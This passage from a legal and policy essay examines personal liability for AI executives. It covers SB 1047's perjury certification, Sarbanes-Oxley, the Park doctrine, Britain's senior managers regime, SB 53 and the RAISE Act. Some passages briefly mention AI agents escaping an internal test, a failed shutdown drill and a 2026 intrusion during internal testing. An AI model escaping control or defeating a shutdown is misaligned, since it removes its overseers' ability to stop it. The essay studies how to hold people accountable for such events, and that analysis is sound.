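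The difficult case is an officer who signs the certificate without reading it. If the shutdown drill failed and nobody told him, he would not know the certificate was false. But section 125 of the Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement they know to be false. The officer's defence would be that he honestly believed the certificate. That defence is fairly good if the head of safety had assured him that everything was in order, but poor if he had no idea either way.

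SB 1047 put the certifying officer in a worse position by requiring him to describe his own checks. If he had made none, he could either admit that to the Frontier Model Division or invent some. A lie about which documents he read is far easier to prove than a lie about a model's dangers. This requirement was probably the best-drafted part of the clause, but the bill set no minimum for the checks, so an officer could truthfully write that he had relied on a one-page memo.

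The clause applied only to people who signed the certification. If an engineer had hidden the failed drill from an honest chief technology officer, neither would probably have been liable under it, because the engineer had sworn nothing and the officer had not lied. The manager in the invented case, who approved an overnight test behind a weak filter, would also have faced little risk under the clause, because she was too junior to sign.

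### The argument about jail

Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, made the best-known attack on the clause in a June 2024 letter to Wiener. It argued that developers cannot predict every use of their models and "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate" misuse (quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento*, 2024).

Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called this "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie and that "good faith mistakes are not perjury". By his account, harms that result from a model and wrong predictions about how it will perform are not perjury either.

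Wiener was right about the main point. No version of the bill made it a crime to fail to foresee misuse, and perjury has always required more than being wrong. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reached the same conclusion from California's legal test for perjury, which requires that the defendant knew the information was false.

Another common complaint was that developers had to promise the impossible. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* argued that the exemption would make developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The February wording gave this complaint some support, since excluding a possibility can sound like a guarantee if the reader overlooks the word "reasonably". By June 5 the bill's text expressly ruled out that reading.

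Wiener twice simplified the law in his own favour. He told the investors that criminal liability was "limited to people who intentionally lie to the government", which leaves out section 125 and the officer who signs without knowing whether the statement is true. He also said that start-ups were not covered, but the July 3 text had no minimum cost for a company that modified someone else's covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 calculations. If 10^26 calculations cost about $100 million, 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Wiener added a $10 million minimum for such companies in August.

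The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made more careful versions of the objection. Its *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new agency could land a developer in jail. That is correct if the developer knowingly misrepresents them.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) granted in an August 2 letter to Wiener that he was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but pointed out that the legal test was "willfulness", meaning willingness to do the act and knowledge of the facts. This does not help the firm's argument much, because an officer who is honestly mistaken still lacks that knowledge.

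Andreessen Horowitz's better argument was that officers would have to swear to something vague. The certificate had to set out the "nature and magnitude" of harms that a model "may reasonably cause". An officer might know of an internal memo describing a terrible outcome and leave it out because it seemed far-fetched. If the outcome then occurred, she might have to explain the omission to a prosecutor. She would have a good defence, but making it might take a year and a great deal of money. The firm predicted that lawyers would therefore tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates nearly useless to the agency. This is plausible, given how share prospectuses list risk factors. The firm also cited a study of financial disclosures, which found that analysts make worse decisions when disclosure exceeds a certain amount.

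The trade group Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, was also more worried about investigations than convictions. It imagined a hacker who writes his own malicious code and uses a model only to polish an email that tricks staff at a plant into giving up their passwords. It suggested that the developer "might be investigated for perjury". A conviction would require that someone at the developer had sworn to something they knew was false, which nobody in this example had done. But a local prosecutor could open an investigation with little evidence, and Brookings mentions the same worry about an ambitious prosecutor. This danger was probably small, because perjury charges are rare and intent is hard to prove.

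### The August amendments and the veto

Unlike the investors, Anthropic offered in a July 2024 letter to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It wanted the state to act before any harm only if a company failed to publish or follow a safety protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. It also wanted courts to consider the quality of the protocol after a disaster, and it wanted the bill to drop the Frontier Model Division. This narrower law would still have punished lying about safety, with the company paying the penalty.

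Wiener accepted many of these changes on August 15. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, listed them in a public summary, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. According to Calvin, the amendments removed the penalty of perjury and left the bill with "no new criminal liability". They also abolished the Division and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases.

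The final version of *SB 1047*, passed by both houses of the California Legislature, dropped the oath but kept almost everything else about the certificate. The chief technology officer or someone more senior still had to sign a yearly "statement of compliance" and explain how they had verified it. The statement now went to the Attorney General.

The bill had included civil penalties since February, so the August amendments did not swap criminal penalties for civil ones, as people often say. The civil penalties ran up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. The amendments narrowed them to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If the Attorney General had discovered a false statement before anyone was hurt, he could have asked a court for an order against the company but not for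 this fine.

The final bill let the state fine an outside auditor who knowingly misrepresented something in an audit report, even if no one was harmed, but it had no equivalent penalty for the officer who signed the company's own statement. Calvin wrote that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still apply. Knowingly filing a false "instrument" in a public office is a felony in California, and a prosecutor might have tried to use that law. Brookings describes the remaining liability as civil, so people who followed the bill closely disagreed about what kind it was.

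Brookings doubts that removing the penalty of perjury made much practical difference, because convictions are so rare. It thinks the limit on lawsuits before harm occurs, which Anthropic had requested, mattered much more. It seems right that few people would have gone to prison, but executives may read a document more carefully when they sign it under penalty of perjury, even if prosecutors rarely bring cases.

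Dropping the oath did not win over the industry. A coalition letter published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024) acknowledged the change but said the amendments left "the vast majority" of the bill's problems in place. Anthropic wrote to Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this.

By the time Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, it no longer required sworn certification. His main objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

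### The precedent in company accounts

The United States has more than twenty years of experience with executives certifying their companies' claims. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose leaders said they had not known what was in the accounts. Two sections of the act make that excuse harder to use.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for internal controls, the procedures meant to alert them to errors and fraud, and confirm that they have told the auditors about any serious weakness in those controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission enforces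 this section in civil cases.

Section 906 adds a separate certificate with criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing it does not meet the requirements can receive up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification was wilful, the maximum is a $5 million fine and 20 years in prison, which is five times the longest sentence for perjury in California.

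Prosecutors first tried section 906 on a chief executive at HealthSouth, a hospital company in Alabama that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part, and they testified against its founder, Richard Scrushy. His lawyers argued that these men had run the fraud and kept it from him. In June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. One of the five, Weston Smith, had admitted false certification among other crimes, so the section did produce a conviction at HealthSouth, but not of the man at the top. (In 2009 a judge in a civil case found Scrushy responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.)

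Convictions under section 906 have been rare ever since, partly because a prosecutor who can show that an executive knew the accounts were false can normally also prove securities fraud or wire fraud, which carry sentences at least as long. An AI executive who lied about a shutdown drill might not have committed any other serious crime, so a perjury clause could matter more for AI safety than section 906 has for accounting.

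The low number of convictions would not matter if the signatures had made the accounts more honest, but the evidence on that is mixed. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported in 2008 that after the Act, companies made less use of accounting adjustments to make their earnings look better, but more use of real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act also introduced a new regulator for auditors and stricter tests of internal controls, at a time when companies were under close scrutiny after Enron, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the certificates.

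A cleaner test came in the summer of 2002, when the Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their recent accounts under oath. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that investors hardly reacted, whether or not a company's leaders certified on time. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked only at bank holding companies and found that share prices rose when their chief executives certified. Banks' accounts are unusually hard to judge from outside, so investors may learn more from an oath about them. If that explanation is right, it is mildly encouraging for sworn certification in AI, because a frontier developer's safety work is even harder to judge from outside.

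Less encouragingly, Cohen and his colleagues found that companies whose executives had to vouch for the numbers began changing the activities that the numbers measured. Under SB 1047, each developer would have written its own safety protocol, and an officer who had to swear that staff had followed it would have had reason to prefer an undemanding one. The bill tried to prevent this by requiring the protocol to provide reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk, so the officer would again have had to make a judgement.

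### Whether safety can be certified like an account

Accountants can check a company's accounts for a past year against detailed standards and bank statements. As Andreessen Horowitz objected, AI safety has no agreed measures of this kind for auditors or companies to use. A test can show that a model helped with an attack, but failing to get such help may only mean that the testers did not ask in the right way.

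Financial accounts are also full of forecasts, so the contrast is not quite as sharp as it sounds. A bank has to estimate how many of its borrowers will default, and its chief executive certifies the result. This is tolerable because the bank follows a known method, the auditor tests that method, and the executive vouches for it without promising that the borrowers will pay.

A developer could certify a good deal about safety on the same basis. An officer can know whether the shutdown worked in the last drill, which tests the company ran, what they found, and whether anyone overrode the protocol, because these are facts about the past that someone in the company can check. An oath that a model is safe, or that the remaining risk is reasonable, is much less useful, because an officer can sincerely believe it and be completely wrong, or lie and claim to have believed it. SB 1047 put both kinds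 of statement under one signature, and its opponents concentrated on the second kind.

New York's financial regulator already uses something close to the narrower version. Since 2018 it has required banks, insurers and other firms to certify each year that they comply with its cybersecurity rules. These rules resemble AI safety duties because they concern attacks that have not happened yet. Under changes made in 2023, a firm's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must both sign. A firm that has not fully complied can instead file an acknowledgement that identifies the gaps and gives a timetable for closing them.

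SB 1047 lacked that last option. An officer who discovered in the week of the deadline that staff had skipped part of the protocol would have had no way to say so in the filing. He could have refused to sign, which would also have put the company in breach of its filing duty, or signed a false certification and hoped the lapse went unnoticed. A clause meant to make executives truthful should let them report noncompliance in the filing.

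The New York certificates are not sworn, and the firm has tended to pay the penalties. In 2021 the brokerage National Securities Corporation paid $3 million to settle a case that the regulator brought partly over a false certification.

The main benefit of any such certificate may come before the officer signs it. After 2002, many chief executives protected themselves by making the managers below them sign internal certificates first, which led to questions being asked at lower levels of the company. An OpenAI executive who had to describe her checks under oath would have had a personal reason to ask the on-call staff what they had seen in June 2026. It is uncertain whether she would have asked them or understood the answer.

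### What California and New York require now

Senator Wiener's office says that Newsom set up a working group on frontier models after the veto. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the group's work, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, according to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws.

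SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, but it does not require sworn statements. It also forbids large developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists two late changes that softened the bill: a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and an exemption for statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

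Even with the second change, SB 53 is stricter than perjury about what counts as a violation, because it exempts a statement only if it is both honest and reasonable. If an executive announces, without asking anyone, that the company's shutdown works, the company can be liable even though he believed it. Under the old clause, an honest belief would probably have protected him.

However, the developer pays the penalty, not the executive, and $1 million is a small cost for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing. SB 53 does not designate a senior signatory or provide for a prison term or a ban from the industry. In theory, an officer who personally deceived the state could still face a charge under an older law, but SB 53 does not increase that risk.

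New York's equivalent is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents it required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The agreement cut the maximum civil penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Here too, the developer pays the penalties. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

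Both states have therefore kept the duty to tell the truth about safety but moved it from a named officer to the company. A legislature could build on these laws to move it back. It could require the officer responsible for the published framework to certify a few checkable facts about it each year, with an option to admit failures, and apply the perjury statute only to those facts. The best-known proposals of 2026, from Hawley and Murphy, Sanders and Uthmeier, do not depend on what an executive has signed.

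## Liability attached to a senior post

The law can make an executive liable for a violation because she held a post with the power to prevent it, even if she signed nothing, took no part in it and didn't know about it. A prosecutor or regulator has to show what her job was and what she could have done about the violation, which is usually far easier than showing what she knew or intended.

The United States has applied a criminal version of this rule to food and medicines since at least the 1940s, and Britain has applied a regulatory version to bankers since 2016. American prosecutors decide who was responsible after the event, whereas a British bank must name the responsible person in advance.

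### The drug wholesaler and the supermarket president

Lawyers call the American rule the responsible corporate officer doctrine. It goes back to the prosecution of Dotterweich, the president of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them to other states under its own labels. Prosecutors charged him and the company with three counts of shipping mislabelled or adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments.

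In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Dotterweich's conviction by five votes to four. It held that the offence covers everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction. It reasoned that somebody had to bear the risk of bad drugs, and that Congress preferred to put it on people who could at least find out about the danger rather than on a helpless public. The court refused to specify which employees had a responsible share, calling it "too treacherous" even to give examples. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that the statute never mentioned company officers.

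The court gave a clearer test 32 years later. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found droppings and gnawed packaging at the Baltimore warehouse, and the FDA wrote to him again. Park asked the company's head of legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore manager was already dealing with the problem. When the inspectors came back in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner but rodents had still got into some of the food.

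Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and said that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates and could have done nothing more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3 in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under the Court's test, the prosecution must show that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so; holding the title of president is not enough. The Philadelphia letter weakened Park's defense because it showed that he already had reason to doubt the subordinates he relied on.

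A defendant can argue that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it. The court hinted that this defence would not have saved Park, because even if a president could not oversee daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still have been able to keep 16 warehouses reasonably clean.

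The punishments were light. Park paid $50 a count, or $250 in total. Dotterweich had received a $500 fine on each count and 60 days of probation.

### Prison for two egg producers

The doctrine became more frightening after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the facts in *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016). From 2006, tests of the hens and barns found salmonella increasingly often. The DeCosters hired consultants who had helped them get rid of it at their farms in Maine, but did not follow all of the consultants' advice in Iowa. Before July 2010 they tested the eggs only once, and that test found no salmonella.

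Federal health officials estimated that the eggs made about 56,000 people sick. Inspectors found rodents in the laying houses and manure piled to the rafters. The company pleaded guilty to bribing an inspector and to other offences. Father and son each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers, and prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

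The appeals court upheld the sentences two to one, but its three judges disagreed about what the doctrine requires. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that an officer is liable for his own failure to prevent a violation, not for what his subordinates did, and that the DeCosters had been negligent. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result only because of the negligence. He read *Park* as requiring negligence, and thought that imprisoning someone only for a subordinate's offence would raise serious constitutional problems. Judge Arlen Beam dissented because he thought prison required a guilty mind, and he doubted that the DeCosters had even been negligent.

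Whether the doctrine requires negligence would matter a great deal in AI. If the manager in the hypothetical case took every precaution and the agents still escaped, she could be guilty under a strict rule because she had the power to cancel the test, but she would be innocent on Gruender's reading, which requires negligence.

The Constitution also limits the sentence. According to the Eighth Circuit, a legislature can punish an offence of this kind without requiring proof of a guilty mind if the penalty is "relatively small" and a conviction does not gravely damage the defendant's reputation. The court thought a maximum of one year in prison was small enough, and contrasted this with another court's ruling that a felony carrying up to two years was not. Congress could probably copy the food rule for AI only as a misdemeanour. A 20-year sentence like the one in Sanders's bill would almost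 certainly require proof of what the defendant knew or intended.

### How prosecutors have used it

Prosecutors rarely charge anyone over unsafe food. Marler Blog's *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years*, by a lawyer who sues food companies, counts 18 American prosecutions, which sent twelve people to federal prison. Most of the twelve had lied, cheated or obstructed investigators. Two brothers whose cantaloupes killed 33 people received probation because there was no evidence that they knew the fruit was contaminated. *Eighteen Cases* concludes that prosecutors care less about the number of victims than about whether they can prove that somebody lied.

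If that is right, prosecutors mostly do not use the doctrine to convict executives whose knowledge nobody can prove, which is the use that attracts AI campaigners. They use it as a fallback. For example, they charged the former president of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, with seven felonies for allegedly concealing a listeria outbreak. After ten of the twelve jurors voted to acquit him, they accepted a guilty plea to one misdemeanour and a $100,000 fine.

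Ravi Chermala, whose job resembled that of a head of safety, was also charged with misdemeanours. He was director of quality assurance at a plant that made breakfast cereal for Kellogg's, and he admitted telling subordinates to withhold information from the company.

Federal policy has since turned against the doctrine. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to concentrate on people who knowingly break regulations and cause significant harm. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), strict liability offences are now "generally disfavored". The order did not change the food and drug law itself, as the law firm Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025) points out. Marler Blog adds that two more food executives have since pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and received probation, though at least one of them, Johannes Vulto, did so before the order. (His cheese had killed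 two people.)

Probation was already the usual outcome, so it is hard to say how much the order has changed. But an administration that dislikes charging egg producers without proof of knowledge would probably dislike charging AI executives that way too. A state could pass its own version and leave enforcement to its own prosecutors.

### Naming the responsible person in advance

Few of the people who ran Britain's failed banks were penalised after the 2008 financial crisis, partly because regulators could not establish who had been in charge of what. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, is meant to make those responsibilities clear before anything goes wrong. It is enforced by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees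 how financial firms behave towards customers and markets.

A firm first identifies which of its jobs count as senior management functions under the regulators' rules. It must check that the candidate for each is fit and proper, and a regulator must approve the appointment. The firm then writes a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager and keeps a map of how the statements fit together. The map should make it obvious if nobody is responsible for an important activity.

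Once in post, a manager must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that his part of the business complies with the regulators' requirements. Parliament meant to make managers prove that they had done so, but dropped the idea in 2016, so the regulator must prove that they did not. Regulators can fine or publicly censure a manager, restrict what he does, or ban him from the industry. The FCA banned Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, for approving a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. The FCA also forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff, which addresses much of the indemnification problem.

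Some staff below the senior managers, such as certain traders and advisers, could still do serious damage. The firm itself must certify each year that these staff are fit for their jobs.

### The man in charge of TSB's computers

The best example of "reasonable steps" concerns Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, it wanted to move TSB to a new version of Sabadell's computer platform. Abarca was responsible for managing the move and the relationship with SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiaries building the platform. TSB's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would make the bank's systems unstable.

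According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), TSB moved a few services early and had problems with each move, but Abarca did not get the bank to formally reassess whether SABIS could handle the rest. About two weeks before the main move, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied on assurances from SABIS's own suppliers, which came with caveats. Abarca assured the board, which never saw the letter, that SABIS was ready and the letter was reliable. He had not checked whether SABIS had critically assessed its suppliers' assurances.

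TSB moved its data over a weekend in April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but customers had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking and in all 550 branches. The failures affected 1.9 million people, and TSB took until December to fully resolve them.

In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620. It took 15% of his annual income of about £777,000 to reflect the seriousness of the breach, then gave him a 30% discount for settling. The bank had already paid the PRA £18.9 million.

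The PRA fined Abarca because he had good reason to check a supplier's promise and did not, which put his conduct "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It accepted that he had always believed the bank would move only when it was ready, and he had already been instrumental in postponing the move once.

Anthropic's three incidents had a similar cause. They arose from its misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that worked on its tests. Under a British-style regime, a named person at Anthropic would have been responsible for that relationship. An investigator could have examined what that person did to check the connection without first working out whose job it was.

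### Ten years of results

The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* (2023) identifies Abarca's case as the first of its kind, seven years after the regime began. According to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*, the FCA opened 68 investigations into senior managers over about seven years from 2017, closed 35, and issued final notices against only two people.

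Enforcement has since picked up. The law firm Ashurst reports that between November 2024 and July 2025 the FCA opened cases into 45 individuals, including seven senior managers, three of them chief executives. Some cases concern candour more than competence. The FCA decided to fine the chief executive of BancTrust £99,600 for negligently failing to tell it about matters including an American regulator's investigation of him, according to Mondaq's *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings*.

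So few penalties could mean that managers have become more careful, or that the regulators find these cases slow and hard to prove. The PRA's own 2020 evaluation supports the first explanation, since most of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have an obvious reason to give their regulator favourable answers.

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government's latest assessment, is less favourable. It concludes from ten years of experience that several of the legal requirements add paperwork without improving conduct. Several of the 58 organisations and individuals that responded to the government's consultation complained that the annual certificate had become a formality. The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping senior managers accountable.

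The Treasury plans to take the certification rules out of the statute and let the regulators write lighter ones. It also wants to repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities, though the regulators could keep similar requirements in their own rulebooks. A bill now before Parliament would let firms merely notify the regulators of some senior appointments, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Managers appointed this way would still have the same duties as other senior managers.

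The changes most affect the yearly checks of staff below senior level. For AI, this suggests starting with a short list of powerful posts that excludes most researchers and engineers. A frontier developer also has far fewer important decisions to allocate than a large bank, so the map of who is responsible for them should take less work to draw up.

### Named managers online and fines in China

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 uses the same idea for a much narrower duty. When the communications regulator, Ofcom, demands information from an online service, it can require the company to name a senior manager who can ensure that the company complies. If the company then withholds the information or lies, the manager commits a crime if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this. The more serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison. The Act also makes it a crime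 for a company to ignore certain Ofcom orders about protecting children, and an officer whose consent or neglect led to that crime is guilty too.

An information duty would suit AI well, because people can agree on whether a company answered a regulator's question truthfully even if they disagree about how dangerous its model is.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets regulators fine the person in charge and other "directly responsible" personnel up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) each for serious violations, and bar them from senior posts for a time. In 2022 regulators fined the ride-hailing company DiDi about 8 billion yuan, and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. China's 2023 rules on generative AI refer to this law and others for their penalties, so staff at a Chinese AI developer could in principle face the same fines. Such a fine would be a much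 heavier burden for an engineer who counted as directly responsible than for a wealthy founder.

### The proposals for AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to make the leaders of AI companies personally liable. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of uncontrollable AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he is most worried about systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He argues that ordinary negligence law will not work for these systems, because nobody fully understands them and many parties help to build them. He expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines too small to matter to such rich companies. He hopes that executives who were personally at risk would not build such a system until they could control it.

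In the main text he calls for liability that is "strict and in some cases personal criminal", which sounds like a severe version of *Park*. The more moderate appendix applies strict liability to harm from these systems, but makes executives and board members personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for "the most egregious cases". A developer could avoid strict liability by, for example, showing that its system was weak or narrow, or getting an official agency or accredited auditor to approve a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

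Under Aguirre's plan, people are therefore exposed to liability because of the post they hold, but a claimant or prosecutor still has to prove serious fault. In 1948 the Senate voted for a similar limit in food law, which would have restricted criminal liability to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but the change was dropped in negotiations with the House. If it had become law, Park would probably not have been convicted.

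Tsetis draws on his experience of selling hair growth supplements. American law treats supplements as a kind of food, so the *Park* doctrine applied to him. He writes that personal liability made him push his teams to look for risks, and that it brought problems to him before anyone in the reporting chain could play them down. He also thinks it helped the business by making customers trust the product.

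Besides Anthropic and xAI, he has invested in Positron AI, which works on computing infrastructure, and Lila, which uses AI for scientific research. These investments give his argument some weight, since new legal risks for executives could cost him money. But he also expects accountability to help AI companies as it helped his own, so he is not arguing entirely against his interests. His evidence is his own recollection of founding a successful business, and a founder whom the law had made needlessly cautious might judge its effects differently.

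Like Aguirre, Tsetis proposes narrower liability than *Park*. He would hold executives liable only if they released a system they knew was seriously risky, severely underfunded their safety teams or ignored those teams' warnings, or hid problems from regulators and the public. Most of these require some knowledge, so an executive who never asked about problems might escape liability, although the law Tsetis worked under would have covered her.

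The legal scholars Ross Buckley, Dirk Zetzsche, Douglas Arner and Brian Tang argued in 2021 that regulators should use regimes like Britain's to keep a human responsible for a financial firm's AI, even if nobody at the firm can explain how it reached a decision. According to Simmons & Simmons, the FCA has been looking at how senior managers can meet their duties when their firms use AI.

Slabe cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* in support of his proposed offence for companies, but only to show that American courts can convict a defendant who neither did the forbidden act nor knew about it.

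### Who would hold the duty at a developer

The food cases began with a clear violation, and Park's trial did not have to settle how much rodent infestation was acceptable in a warehouse. A legislature that copied the doctrine for AI would first have to define what the company must not do, and then make certain officers liable for violations. California's SB 53 offers a modest starting point. It already penalises large developers that fail to follow their own published safety frameworks, and extending that liability to officers would take only a few lines of legislation.

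The right officer is easiest to identify for a public release, which has a date, a set of test results and usually the chief executive's approval. If the chief executive can overrule the head of safety's advice, the chief executive should hold the duty, even if the company has a release committee. TSB's board knew of the plan to move the bank's systems and supervised it, but Abarca still had to answer for the assurance he gave about SABIS.

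Responsibility for a training run is less clear-cut, because the danger may appear halfway through. A model could show an unexpected ability to hack in the second month, and someone would have to decide whether to continue. The duty would most naturally fall on whoever can halt the run without asking permission, which at many companies would be the head of research. The chief executive who approved the budget could halt it too. *Park* would allow a prosecutor to charge both, since the court said expressly that responsibility need not be limited to one person.

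A map of responsibilities would help most with internal deployment, meaning the use of a model inside the company. The July 2026 intrusion began during internal testing of models, and no single person is known to have had both the warnings and the power to stop the tests. A British-style regime would have required OpenAI to put one senior person in charge of unreleased models while they were running. That person could not have used ignorance alone as a defence, because a regulator could have asked what he had done to make sure that an alert like the one on June 27 reached him.

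Under *Park*, a prosecutor would have had to argue afterwards about who had the power to stop the tests. The leaders could hardly have denied having it. The on-call staff might have faced more risk of liability than they deserved, because they saw the alert and advised that the run could continue.

Companies could also abuse the map by giving the duty to a head of safety who has no authority over the launch date. In *Park*, the Supreme Court referred to officers with responsibility and "power commensurate with that responsibility", and an AI statute should require the same match. The simplest rule would be that only someone who can stop a run or a release on their own authority can hold the duty for it. If the company names somebody without that power, the duty should go to the chief executive.

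### Reasonable steps when experts disagree

Another banker could easily have recognised most of Abarca's mistakes. Tests were unfinished, the earlier moves had gone badly, and he accepted a supplier's assurances without verifying them. AI executives will often face a harder problem. Suppose a developer's safety team thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. A reputable outside evaluator puts the chance at one in a thousand. The chief executive sides with the evaluator and releases the model.

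If the regulator had to show that no reasonable executive would have agreed with the evaluator, it would usually lose. The more experts disagree, the wider the range of reasonable responses. An executive could even make liability less likely by seeking out a respectable expert known to be relaxed about the risk.

A regulator would do better to examine how she made the decision. It could ask whether she found out why the two estimates were so far apart, whether the company completed the tests it had planned, and whether the board saw the safety team's objection in the team's own words. If a warning sign appeared after the release, it could ask whether she reconsidered the decision. A regulator can check these things without knowing which estimate was right. The PRA's case against Abarca rested largely on similar questions.

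This would catch careless executives, but not one who studies the disagreement thoroughly, records it and releases a dangerous model anyway. Aguirre believes that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, so for him no procedure, however careful, could make building it reasonable. His plan partly addresses the problem by giving developers a reason to have an agency or auditor approve the safety case, so the executive is no longer the only judge of whether the risk is acceptable.

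A strict version of *Park* would avoid arguments about what was reasonable, because the outcome alone would decide whether there had been a violation. But an AI executive can nearly always decline to run or release a model, so she could almost never claim that she was powerless to prevent the violation. She would be guilty after an accident even if every expert she consulted had told her the model was safe.

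A legislature could narrow the disagreement by writing some of the steps into law. It could require particular tests before a release, or forbid a release while a specified kind of objection from the safety team remains unanswered. A court judging the named executive would then ask whether the company had followed those rules, which is much closer to the question Park's jury had to decide. The rules would need frequent revision as models changed, so the legislature would probably have to leave the details to a regulator with technical staff, as Britain does for its banks.

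## New offences for reckless or negligent AI development

Some scholars and legislators want to make carelessness in dangerous AI development an offence in itself. It would apply to people whatever their job and whether or not they had signed anything, as the law already does to anyone who fires a gun into a crowded street. A legislature that agreed would have to decide whether the offence requires that somebody was hurt, and whether the defendant must have been aware of the danger.

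### Punishing danger before harm

Criminal law usually applies only after harm occurs. A builder who leaves a scaffold loose for a week without an accident will probably never be prosecuted, but if it falls and kills a pedestrian, he may be charged with manslaughter. The death shows that the scaffold was dangerous and alerts the police. Prosecuting people for risk alone also raises a concern about liberty. Everyone who drives takes small risks with other people's lives, and a state that could prosecute any risk it disliked would have great power over ordinary life.

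These reasons are weaker when the harm would be enormous or impossible to repair, and endangerment offences let prosecutors act before it happens. Under the *Model Penal Code*, recklessly doing something that may put someone else in danger of death or serious injury is a misdemeanour, even if no one is hurt. New York has a felony version, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for people who create a grave risk of death with "depraved indifference to human life". California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters, has no general endangerment offence, only narrower ones such as reckless driving.

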